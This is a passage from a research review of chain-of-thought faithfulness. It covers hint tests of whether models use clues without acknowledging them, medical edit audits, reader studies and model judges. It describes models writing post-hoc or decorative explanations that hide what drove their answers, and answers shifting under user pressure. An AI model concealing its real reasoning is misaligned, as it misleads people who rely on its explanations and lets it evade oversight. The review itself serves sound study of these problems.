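This is weak evidence, because the model changed its answer under pressure from the user on only 25 mathematics problems, and the uncertainty range is 17% to 52%. A chain that changes along with the answer may also be unfaithful, because the pressure could have changed both.

### Hard questions with easy hints

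METR tested the argument more directly in 2025, with a variant of the hint test. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a right answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others were small puzzles. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

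They also measured how often the model could work out each clue without writing anything. For clues it could almost never work out that way, they examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the work nor mentioned the clue.

METR's standard doesn't require a chain to be truthful about where the work came from. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". If a model falsely writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, and then adds 7 to get 23, its chain passes because it contains the calculation. When METR counted chains as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

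METR then gave another model the problem and the chain, but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. The model detected 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. If one solution in a hundred relied on a clue, the model would correctly flag about 99 of 10,000 solutions and wrongly flag about 376. It could pick out chains for closer inspection, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a particular solution relied on a clue.

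Anthropic seemed to find the opposite in its own hint tests that year. Chains were on average less faithful on harder questions, and the unfaithful ones were longer. But a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. METR copied three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could use them without writing anything. A model that uses such a hint doesn't need to write down how it really reached the answer, even on a hard question.

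A written solution can also misstate how the answer was found when the model guessed or remembered it. Proving that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions only for n = 1 takes several steps, but guessing "only n = 1" takes none, so the model can answer without writing a proof.

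## Do clinical explanations respond to the clinical evidence?

A doctor who reads a model's explanation of a diagnosis needs to know whether the explanation depends on the patient's findings. Researchers can test this by changing a finding and checking whether the explanation and the diagnosis change too. But many such changes should not affect the diagnosis. For example, a patient with crushing chest pain and a heart tracing typical of a heart attack is most likely having one, whether the patient is 55 or 75. A model that gives the same diagnosis at both ages may have ignored age, or it may have taken age into account correctly, so an unchanged diagnosis does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful.

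Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tried to get around this problem by checking the chain as well as the answer. They took 200 questions from each of four medical question sets (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU) and tested 14 models on them. Nine were ordinary open-weight models, four of these specialised for medicine, two were open-weight reasoning models, and three were closed commercial models. They edited the questions in six ways:

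| Edit | Example | Should a faithful chain react? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fact | Drop one sentence from the case | Yes |
| Change age or sex | "man" becomes "woman" | Yes |
| Add a distractor | The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily | No |
| Negate a finding | "reports" becomes "does not report" | Yes |
| Reverse severity | "acute" becomes "chronic" | Yes |
| Change the timing | "two weeks" becomes "two years" | No |

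Xu and colleagues call an edit destructive if a faithful chain of thought should react to it. The classification in the last row is debatable, since a two-year cough suggests different diseases from a two-week one, but the software could change a time phrase in only about 1% of the questions.

### The Chain-Decoupling Rate

The audit's main measure covers changes of age or sex, negated findings and reversed severity. Each of these puts a new word into the question, and software can search the new chain for it. (For negated findings, any negation in the chain counts.) The Chain-Decoupling Rate is the probability that neither the chain nor the answer reacts:

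CDR = (edits where the chain doesn't mention the change and the answer stays the same) / (all edits)

One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. After "acute" became "chronic", the model's new chain still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer was the same. This edit is one of the 694 in the bottom left of Llama's table (the counts follow from the published percentages):

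| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the change | 124 | 36 |
| Chain doesn't mention it | 694 | 111 |

Llama's rate is 694 / 965, or 71.9%. These are the results for all 11 open-weight models:

| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, different answer | Not mentioned, different answer | Neither reacts (CDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
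| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 1.9% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 13.5% | 79.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical, reasoning) | 3.6% | 0.7% | 16.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.2% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 11.5% | 71.9% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 13.3% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 68.1% |
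| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version (reasoning) | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 13.5% | 8.4% | 52.5% | 25.6% |
| All | 7.6% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 72.9% |

The closed models have no rate because Xu and colleagues did not store their chains.

A low rate isn't necessarily good. Meditron-7B has the lowest rate because its answers often changed while its chains didn't mention the edit. It also got only 24% of the original questions right. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B have high rates partly because their chains are too short to mention much, averaging about 21 words compared with about 160 for the panel.

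The word search makes mistakes, but they don't seem to explain the result. In a sample one of the researchers labelled by hand, the search found 97% of the chains that had registered the edit, but only 49% of the chains it flagged had registered it. When a model judge assessed whether the reasoning used the edit, the overall rate was 74.3%.

A bigger problem is that an explanation can be sound without mentioning the edited fact. The published figures on how often each edit could be applied imply that more than half of the edits changed the patient's age or sex. If a chain explains a diagnosis from blood results and refers only to "the patient", it counts as decoupled when the patient's sex changes, even if sex has no bearing on the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues concede that their rule can't detect when a model considers a new fact and decides, without mentioning it, that the answer still holds.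 A separate rate for negated findings would be more informative, because a chain that still relies on a fever after an edit has removed it is wrong about the case.

### How often the original answer still stood

Two board-certified clinicians examined 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer. This is good evidence that an unchanged answer to an edited question is often correct.

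The figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts ambiguous cases as unchanged. Both clinicians explicitly judged the answer unchanged for only 60.4% of the questions, and their kappa was 0.25. About a quarter of the sample also consisted of distractors, which were not supposed to change the answer. One clinician considered only 54.8% of the edited questions valid and the other only 36.5%, perhaps because the age edits turn children into pensioners, or the reverse, without adjusting the rest of the case.

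If the original answer is nearly always still defensible, we learn little from the answer half of the Chain-Decoupling Rate. The remaining evidence is that the chains mentioned the change in only 10.5% of cases.

The clinicians also judged 75 cases in which a model's answer had changed after an edit. One clinician considered the change harmful in 17.3% of cases and the other in 33.3%, and they agreed that it was harmful in 10 cases (13.3%). A model that reacts to every edit would therefore not necessarily be safer.

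### Hiding the words that a step quotes

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) hid findings instead of changing them. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. The models had to answer in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. A step counted as causal if hiding its quotation changed the answer.

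A step in a chain is causal if hiding its quotation changes the answer. The share of steps that were causal, averaged over all questions, is called causal density. It was 10% for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations were often post-hoc rationalisations.

The paper calls this removing reasoning steps, but the experiment hides part of the question and has the model write a new chain, rather than editing the existing one. It therefore measures how much the answer depends on each piece of evidence, and exam cases usually contain several pieces that support the same diagnosis. In one case, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells with large microbe-filled spaces, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. With "recurrent bacterial infections" hidden, the model can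 still read in the next sentence that bacterial infections have put him in hospital several times. A doctor would give the same diagnosis, so this redundancy undermines the test, as it does single-step deletion in mathematics.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that hiding evidence corrected answers more often than it spoiled them. This comes from comparing rates with different denominators. For ChatGPT, hiding a quotation spoiled 5% of the answers that had been right and corrected 31% of those that had been wrong. But it had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones:

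92 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6 answers spoiled

8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5 answers corrected

When the researchers hid one item of cited evidence at a time, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, Gemini's by 5 points and Claude's by 8. (The paper's text gives 1 point for Claude, but its table and its other rates support 8.) The cited evidence therefore did help the models, though hiding single items had only a slight effect.

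A hint test on the same questions gives clearer evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74–85% of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' never did. However, the researchers read only the two to four sentences of reasoning they had requested with the answer. Earlier hint tests found that many acknowledgements of the hint appear only in a model's separate thinking text.

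### Editing the chain instead of the case

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains of thought. They cut chains short, deleted or swapped steps, changed numbers and inserted irrelevant notes, then let the models continue. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. They infer that the chain is decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the choice of answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which would also require the chain to misdescribe what did drive that choice.

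Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Deleting a single step changed Mistral-7B's answer in 22% of cases, Llama's in 14%, Gemma-2-9B's in 6% and Qwen2.5-14B's in 5%.

A comparison with direct answering supports the same conclusion. Across the nine ordinary open-weight models, writing a chain lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. But it lowered Llama's accuracy by 12.1 points, so Llama's chains were affecting its answers. "Decorative" seems to fit the chains that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B write, but not those of every model in the audit.

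Most of these edits also gave the model no reason to choose a different answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, made edits that did. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images, on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a collection about X-rays and scans. Their main results concern the closed questions, mostly yes-or-no ones. Suppose the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the model writes that it appears to be. GPT-4o-mini changes this one detail, so that the text now describes a heart of normal size, and records the answer that the new text implies, which is "no". The score is

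mediation score = (edits after which the model gives the implied answer) / (edits that imply a different answer)

A high score could mean that the model uses its reasoning, or only that it follows any text it receives. To distinguish these, Bhowal and colleagues supplied the same edited text in several ways. In one, they put it in place of the model's own chain of thought and had the model write only the answer. In the others, they put it in the prompt as evidence and varied who had supposedly written it.

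| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As its own chain | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As evidence, with no such instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |

Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. Deference explains part of MedGemma's behaviour. Its score dropped by 9 points without the instruction to trust the evidence, and it gave a student's note slightly less weight than a senior radiologist's. LLaVA-Med showed neither effect, but it followed text placed where its own chain of thought would go more than four times as often as it followed text that the prompt only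 described as its own.

Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of the questions scored. The experiment shows that text placed where the reasoning goes can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because LLaVA-Med's chains average only 10.7 words on these questions and often just state the answer as a sentence. If the chain says "the heart is of normal size" and the model answers "no", the answer only restates the chain. The experiment also doesn't show why the model originally wrote that the heart was enlarged.

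Following the text can also lead a model to ignore contradictory evidence in the patient's image. When the researchers gave MedGemma the edited text as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%, even though it still had the image. Replacing the image with a grey square made both models follow the text more, by 12.4 points in MedGemma but only 2.4 in LLaVA-Med, which suggests that the image had somewhat reduced MedGemma's reliance on the text.

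The models followed some kinds of edit much less often than others. When the edited text was put in place of the chain of thought, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the text implied after 86.0% of edits about whether something was present, but after only 17.2% of edits that swapped left and right. The figures for MedGemma were 74.3% and 47.4%. There were few left–right edits (29 for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma), but the gap is large, and confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

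### Reasoning about similar cases

Doctors are thought to reuse patterns of reasoning, asking many of the same questions in each case of kidney disease, for example. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) looked for such patterns in 750 chains of thought. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts. GPT-5.4 then turned each chain into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. Patel compared graphs from clinically similar cases with graphs from dissimilar ones.

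The average similarity was 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two graphs extracted from the same chain scored 0.825, so the measure can detect similarity. Patel concludes that the models reach diagnoses without the consistency that experts are thought to show, and suggests that they may build their reasoning from scratch for each case.

The measure is nearly blind to medical content, however. It is a weighted average in which the pattern of links counts for 35% and the share of links that distinguish between diagnoses for 10%. With the prompt that asked for structured reflection, similar cases scored 0.875 and 0.976 on these two components:

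0.35 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.976 ≈ 0.404

Another 0.05 comes from pairs of graphs that both lack descriptive terms such as "acute-onset", because the measure counts a shared absence as a match. This brings the sum to about 0.455 of the total 0.456, so shared findings and diagnoses contribute almost nothing. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466.

Patel therefore also measured content alone. Content overlapped more between similar cases than between dissimilar ones, but both scores were tiny (0.0021 and 0.0006). Even two extractions from the same chain scored only 0.43, partly because the comparison requires labels to match exactly. Allowing for synonyms raised the overlap in findings only from 0.002 to 0.003.

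This is weak evidence that the models' reasoning is unstable. The groups of similar cases are broad, so two patients with lung disease may have few findings in common. Patel had no doctors' reasoning about the same cases for comparison, so nobody knows how consistent an expert would be on this measure. There is clearer evidence that the form of the reasoning is a poor indicator of its success. When two models both diagnosed a case correctly, their graphs were about as similar (0.488) as when both got it wrong (0.484).

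### What clinical rubrics count as good reasoning

Medical schools have long graded written reasoning. With the IDEA tool, graders check students' hospital admission notes for a summary that interprets the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the reasoning, and alternatives. The review *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) compares such tools with newer benchmarks for models. HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by physicians and subtracts marks for harmful content. MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning drawn from 1,453 case reports.

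Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which leading models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the safety-critical ones. The weight given to each criterion therefore matters, because a plain count of criteria met would hide this difference.

Two tools measure how models respond to evidence more directly than a general rubric does. In a script concordance test, the model judges how far a new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis, and its answer is compared with those of an expert panel. Models tended to choose extreme shifts and rarely answered that a finding changed nothing. They may therefore give a finding too much weight when asked about it directly, yet fail to mention it when it is one of many details in a case. MamaBench contains 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis.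 A model that gives the same diagnosis for both cases is therefore wrong on at least one, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the audit by Xu and colleagues.

The same researchers propose a rubric of their own. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, would score seven areas from 1 to 5, including factual accuracy, the reasoning process, uncertainty and safety. Four scores describe the reasoning process:

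- **Validity:** each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. It need not follow by strict logic, because diagnosis deals in probabilities.
- **Coherence:** the reader can follow how the evidence leads to the conclusion.
- **Efficiency:** repetition and irrelevant detail don't obscure what matters. Brevity alone earns nothing.
- **Completeness:** no critical step is missing. An explanation scores 2 if it omits one critical component and this materially weakens the conclusion, and 3 if it lacks only supporting steps.

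They have not yet tested whether clinicians who use the rubric agree with one another.

None of these scores measures faithfulness, and the October review argues that no rubric for correctness or completeness could. A grader can check what an explanation contains but not why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model answers "Chediak-Higashi syndrome" because it memorized the case of the baby with silver hair during training, then writes an explanation that cites the infections, the hair and the blood cells. The explanation deserves full marks for correctness and completeness because every statement is true and no critical finding is missing, but none of those findings produced the answer.

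Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the rubric with separate experiments that change the evidence or the reasoning and observe the effect. They want these experiments to move from multiple-choice questions to open-ended diagnosis from long patient records, where a later entry may overrule an earlier one. If a second biopsy overturns the first but the explanation still relies on the first, it has failed to respond to the evidence, even if the final diagnosis is right.

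## What do people understand when they read a chain?

Doctors and passengers normally read a chain of thought without testing it by deleting steps or planting hints. Researchers study such readers by asking them for ratings or by setting them questions with known answers.

Many people never see the chain itself. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) found that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text.

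### Which earlier sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain affect later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 grade-school mathematics problems, then measured the links between sentences as follows:

1. Choose a target sentence in the chain.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep all the others.
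3. Have the model write the target sentence again, always taking the likeliest next piece of text so that chance plays no part.
4. Have a model judge rate the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. At 2 or below, the target depended on the deleted sentence. At 8 or above, it did not. The researchers left out the cases in between.

Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered the same 50 questions, with bonuses for high scores. For each question, they saw a problem and the chain up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

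They got 29.0% right on average, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a significant difference, and nor did spending longer on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but the shared choice was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

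Scores differed widely between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on chains from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9%, worse than guessing, on those from Qwen3-32B. A score below chance suggests that they were following a sensible rule that led them to the wrong sentence. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the difference may come more from the questions than from the models.

### Why the story misleads

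In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence, which multiplies 4 by 20, depended on the sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep". Most participants thought it depended on an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many. But the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing.

Readers look for the sentence that a person would have needed, but a model can often do without it because the same fact appears elsewhere in its input. Words that a reader would skip may matter more. In another problem, the model worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants linked this question to a calculation of the discount, but it depended on the chain's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to its conclusion.

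A chain may also look coherent only because the model's training examples did, as Puduppully and colleagues point out.

The same examples show the limits of the test. As with other single-step deletions, an unchanged target doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted fact if that fact is repeated elsewhere. The "Okay, let's see" result may mean only that the model was about equally likely to check its answer or to finish, so a tiny change was enough to alter what it did. One label also looks doubtful, because the target, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the replacement, which began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", appear to be the same calculation done in different ways.

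The study is good evidence that people can't predict how deleting a sentence will affect the next one, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem, because participants weren't asked what determined the final answer.

### The best-rated text had no model behind it

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text about the same questions. A typical question lists a man's jobs with dates and asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. The four kinds were:

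- DeepSeek-R1's raw chains
- summaries of those chains by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the chain and the correct answer
- "verified" chains, in which a rule-based program names the type of question and copies out the relevant fact

Each of 100 people saw only one kind and rated five examples from 1 to 5. The paper calls the results medians, but they are probably averages, given their decimals.

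| Statement or question | Raw chains | Summaries | Later explanations | Verified chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
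| How mentally demanding was the task? (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper groups the statements about gaps and consistency under "faithfulness", though the first measures completeness and the second grounding.

The third row shows most clearly that such ratings can't measure whether a chain reflects how the model reached its conclusion. Participants rated the verified chains highest for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, but a program had assembled those chains from the dataset, and no model had used them to reach any conclusion. Participants gave the lowest rating to the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had written on the way to its answer.

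The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text. Raw chains produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and verified chains were among the worst. This suggests that developers shouldn't expect one text to serve both as training material and as an explanation. But the raw chains were much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of style.

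*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studied distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs or, as here, from chains built to look like them. The researchers paired right answers with either correct chains or chains that named the wrong type of question and the wrong fact. On the questions about jobs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on wrong chains, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% with no chains. On questions from a search engine, correct chains gave the highest score, with 20.3% for wrong chains, 26.3% for correct ones and 3.4% for none.

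So neither correct nor wrong chains are reliably better training material. It is also unclear how wrong the chains the models wrote after training were. On the job questions, Qwen3-1.7B still named the right fact 57% of the time after training on wrong chains.

### Accepting wrong answers

Ratings do not show whether a chain helps people decide when to believe the model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for the participants to solve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. About 25 people saw each type of explanation. (The third column follows from the published figures.)

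| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Raw chain | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this for raw chains, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong ones by only about two. Readers of raw chains gave as many correct verdicts as readers of two-sided explanations. With fewer than 200 verdicts per group, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about seven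 points, so even the gap between the best and worst groups could be due to chance.

As the table shows, people who read a raw chain still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the two-sided explanation brought this share noticeably below the level with no explanation. It is not presented as a description of how the model reached its answer, so an explanation can be useful to a reader without being faithful. Participants also rated raw chains and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

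People do better when they can check the steps themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants looked for errors in solutions to mathematics problems. They detected 73.5% of the errors with an ordinary chain and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the same kind of reasoning, and were about seven seconds faster with the graph. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses 42 chains, each with one planted error that readers must find and classify. This is a stricter test than a rating, because the researchers know the correct answers.

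### Rating a car's explanation

An early reader study in driving used explanations not written by a language model. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor talking through his decisions in London traffic. He usually said what he saw, then what he planned to do, and finally made more general remarks. He also mentioned alternatives, such as what would have happened if he had tried to go round a bus.

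The researchers then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the car's action from the traffic lights, the nearby road users and the car's next planned action. Software turned the most influential conditions in a tree into a sentence, such as one saying that the car stops because the light is not green. The sentence therefore reflects, at least roughly, how the forest made its prediction. But a person was driving the car, so it doesn't give the driver's reason for stopping.

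Twenty people with UK driving licences watched twelve four-second clips and rated the explanations from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (correct). On average, 14 of the 20 gave full marks to the explanations of stops, but only about two did so for changes to the right-hand lane. The forest was trained on fewer lane changes and predicted them less accurately. In one published example, it misclassified a lane change as driving straight on, and the explanation given was that the car was moving straight because the light was green. That explanation is fairly faithful to the forest's mistaken prediction, but a viewer would be right to mark it as wrong.

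Newer studies compare language models. *UniDrive* (2026) showed 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 descriptions of driving scenes from two models side by side: UniDrive, which explains risks on the road, and Video-LLaMA, a general video model. The drivers chose which description was more useful for a safe decision, which was more precise, and which AI they would trust more in their own car. They clearly preferred UniDrive.

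Drivers who can see the scene can judge the first two points well. The third requires them to trust a system based on its descriptions, and the study does not test whether those descriptions match how a car would behave. *When2Talk* (2026) cites studies in which people's opinions of a car's explanations depended on the perceived risk, the difficulty of the driving and when the explanation came.

### Getting through a long chain

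Raw chains can be very long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 pieces of text per mathematics question for one small reasoning model.

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about what makes such chains hard to read. The users complained of length and repetition, and several lost track of which premise supported which conclusion once the model began correcting itself. To check a claim, they had to search the web or rely on what they already knew. One of Felder's participants compared a raw chain to "a book without chapters", and another said they missed things because they gave up reading.

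Both groups built visual aids. ReTrace uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a chain into phases, such as the first solution and the later checking, and to summarise each one. Eighteen participants tried plain text and two visual layouts, each with a different problem:

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
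| Error in estimating how much of the chain was checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The layouts made reading easier, and all but one participant preferred them to plain text. The result in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the layouts display the share of checking directly. Participants were not significantly faster with the layouts and did not judge answers better, but the problems were so easy that they left little room for improvement. Several participants were surprised by how much of the text was re-checking. One said that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

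ReasonDiag, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from each step to the conclusions that depend on it. A mathematics student used it to trace the wrong answer in a 97-step chain to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Sixteen users rated the tool, on average, 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 5.44 for showing how errors spread. One complained that dense lines made it impossible to tell which steps were connected. Users still needed considerable effort to explain why a step was wrong.

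These are users' opinions of the tool. The study had no comparison group and did not score the users' diagnoses. The automatic error detector's results also need checking. In a test on 13 chains, it found about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

Such tools may also make a misleading story more convincing. A language model draws ReasonDiag's lines by inferring from the text which statements support which. Levy and colleagues found that the links people perceive between statements are a poor guide to what changes when a sentence is removed. A red line from an early error to the final answer shows where the argument fails, but the model that wrote the chain may have reached that answer in another way. Felder and colleagues state that they do not claim ReTrace shows the model's underlying process.

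### What a reader's rating can establish

Ratings measure plausibility and are good evidence of whether a chain is clear and how tiring it is to read. Readers can also find visible errors if they have the evidence in front of them, as the annotators in the trajectory anchoring study did when they compared chains with the camera images.

Ratings can't establish faithfulness, even when people are explicitly asked to rate it. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. Expert labels, including those in FAITHCOT-BENCH, have the same limitation.

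Readers can still help test whether an explanation is informative about the model. Felder and colleagues point to earlier studies that asked people to predict a model's output, including after a change to its input. A driver could read "I slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" and predict what the car would do without the pedestrian. Researchers could then edit the pedestrian out of the images, run the model on them and score the prediction.

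## How well do model judges stand in for experts?

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade chains of thought instead. Many of the reasoning scores for driving and mathematics come from these model judges. To test how far the scores can be trusted, researchers have experts and a model judge grade the same texts, then compare their scores.

### How a judge arrives at a mark

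Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofGrader, which marks olympiad proofs from 0 to 7. It prompts OpenAI's o3 to act as an expert grader and gives it the problem, a correct reference solution, a marking scheme and the proof. The model returns a whole-number mark, an explanation of how the points add up, and a list of errors. ProofGrader runs this five times and takes the median mark.

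The marking scheme divides the seven points among the steps of a solution. For example, one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of three later steps, so a proof that gets the last step wrong can earn no more than 5. The judge is also instructed in the prompt to give equivalent credit for other valid methods.

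Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts then marked 435 proofs of 145 problems, written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was within one point of the experts' mark 77.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.93 points. A single run of o3 without the reference solution and marking scheme was within one point 49.5% of the time, with an average error of 1.68 points, and tended to give marks that were too high.

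The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the experts worked from the same schemes as the judge and their grading screen offered an optional AI-written judgement. When Ma and colleagues gave the judge newly generated schemes, the average error of a single run rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20 points.

### Why one judge can look both good and bad

Correlation shows whether the judge gives higher marks to the proofs that experts mark higher. Average error is the typical gap in points. For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones:

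weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between judge and expert) / (average squared gap after shuffling the judge's marks among the proofs)

Suppose experts give eight proofs a score of 0 and two proofs a score of 5. One model judge scores every proof two points higher than the experts do, and another gives every proof 0.

| Judge | Correlation | Average error | Within one point | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
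| Always two points too high | 1 | 2.0 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Always 0 | undefined | 1.0 | 80% | 0 |

The first judge ranks the proofs perfectly, but its marks are always more than one point away from the expert's. The second has half the first's average error, but its marks don't distinguish good proofs from worthless ones.

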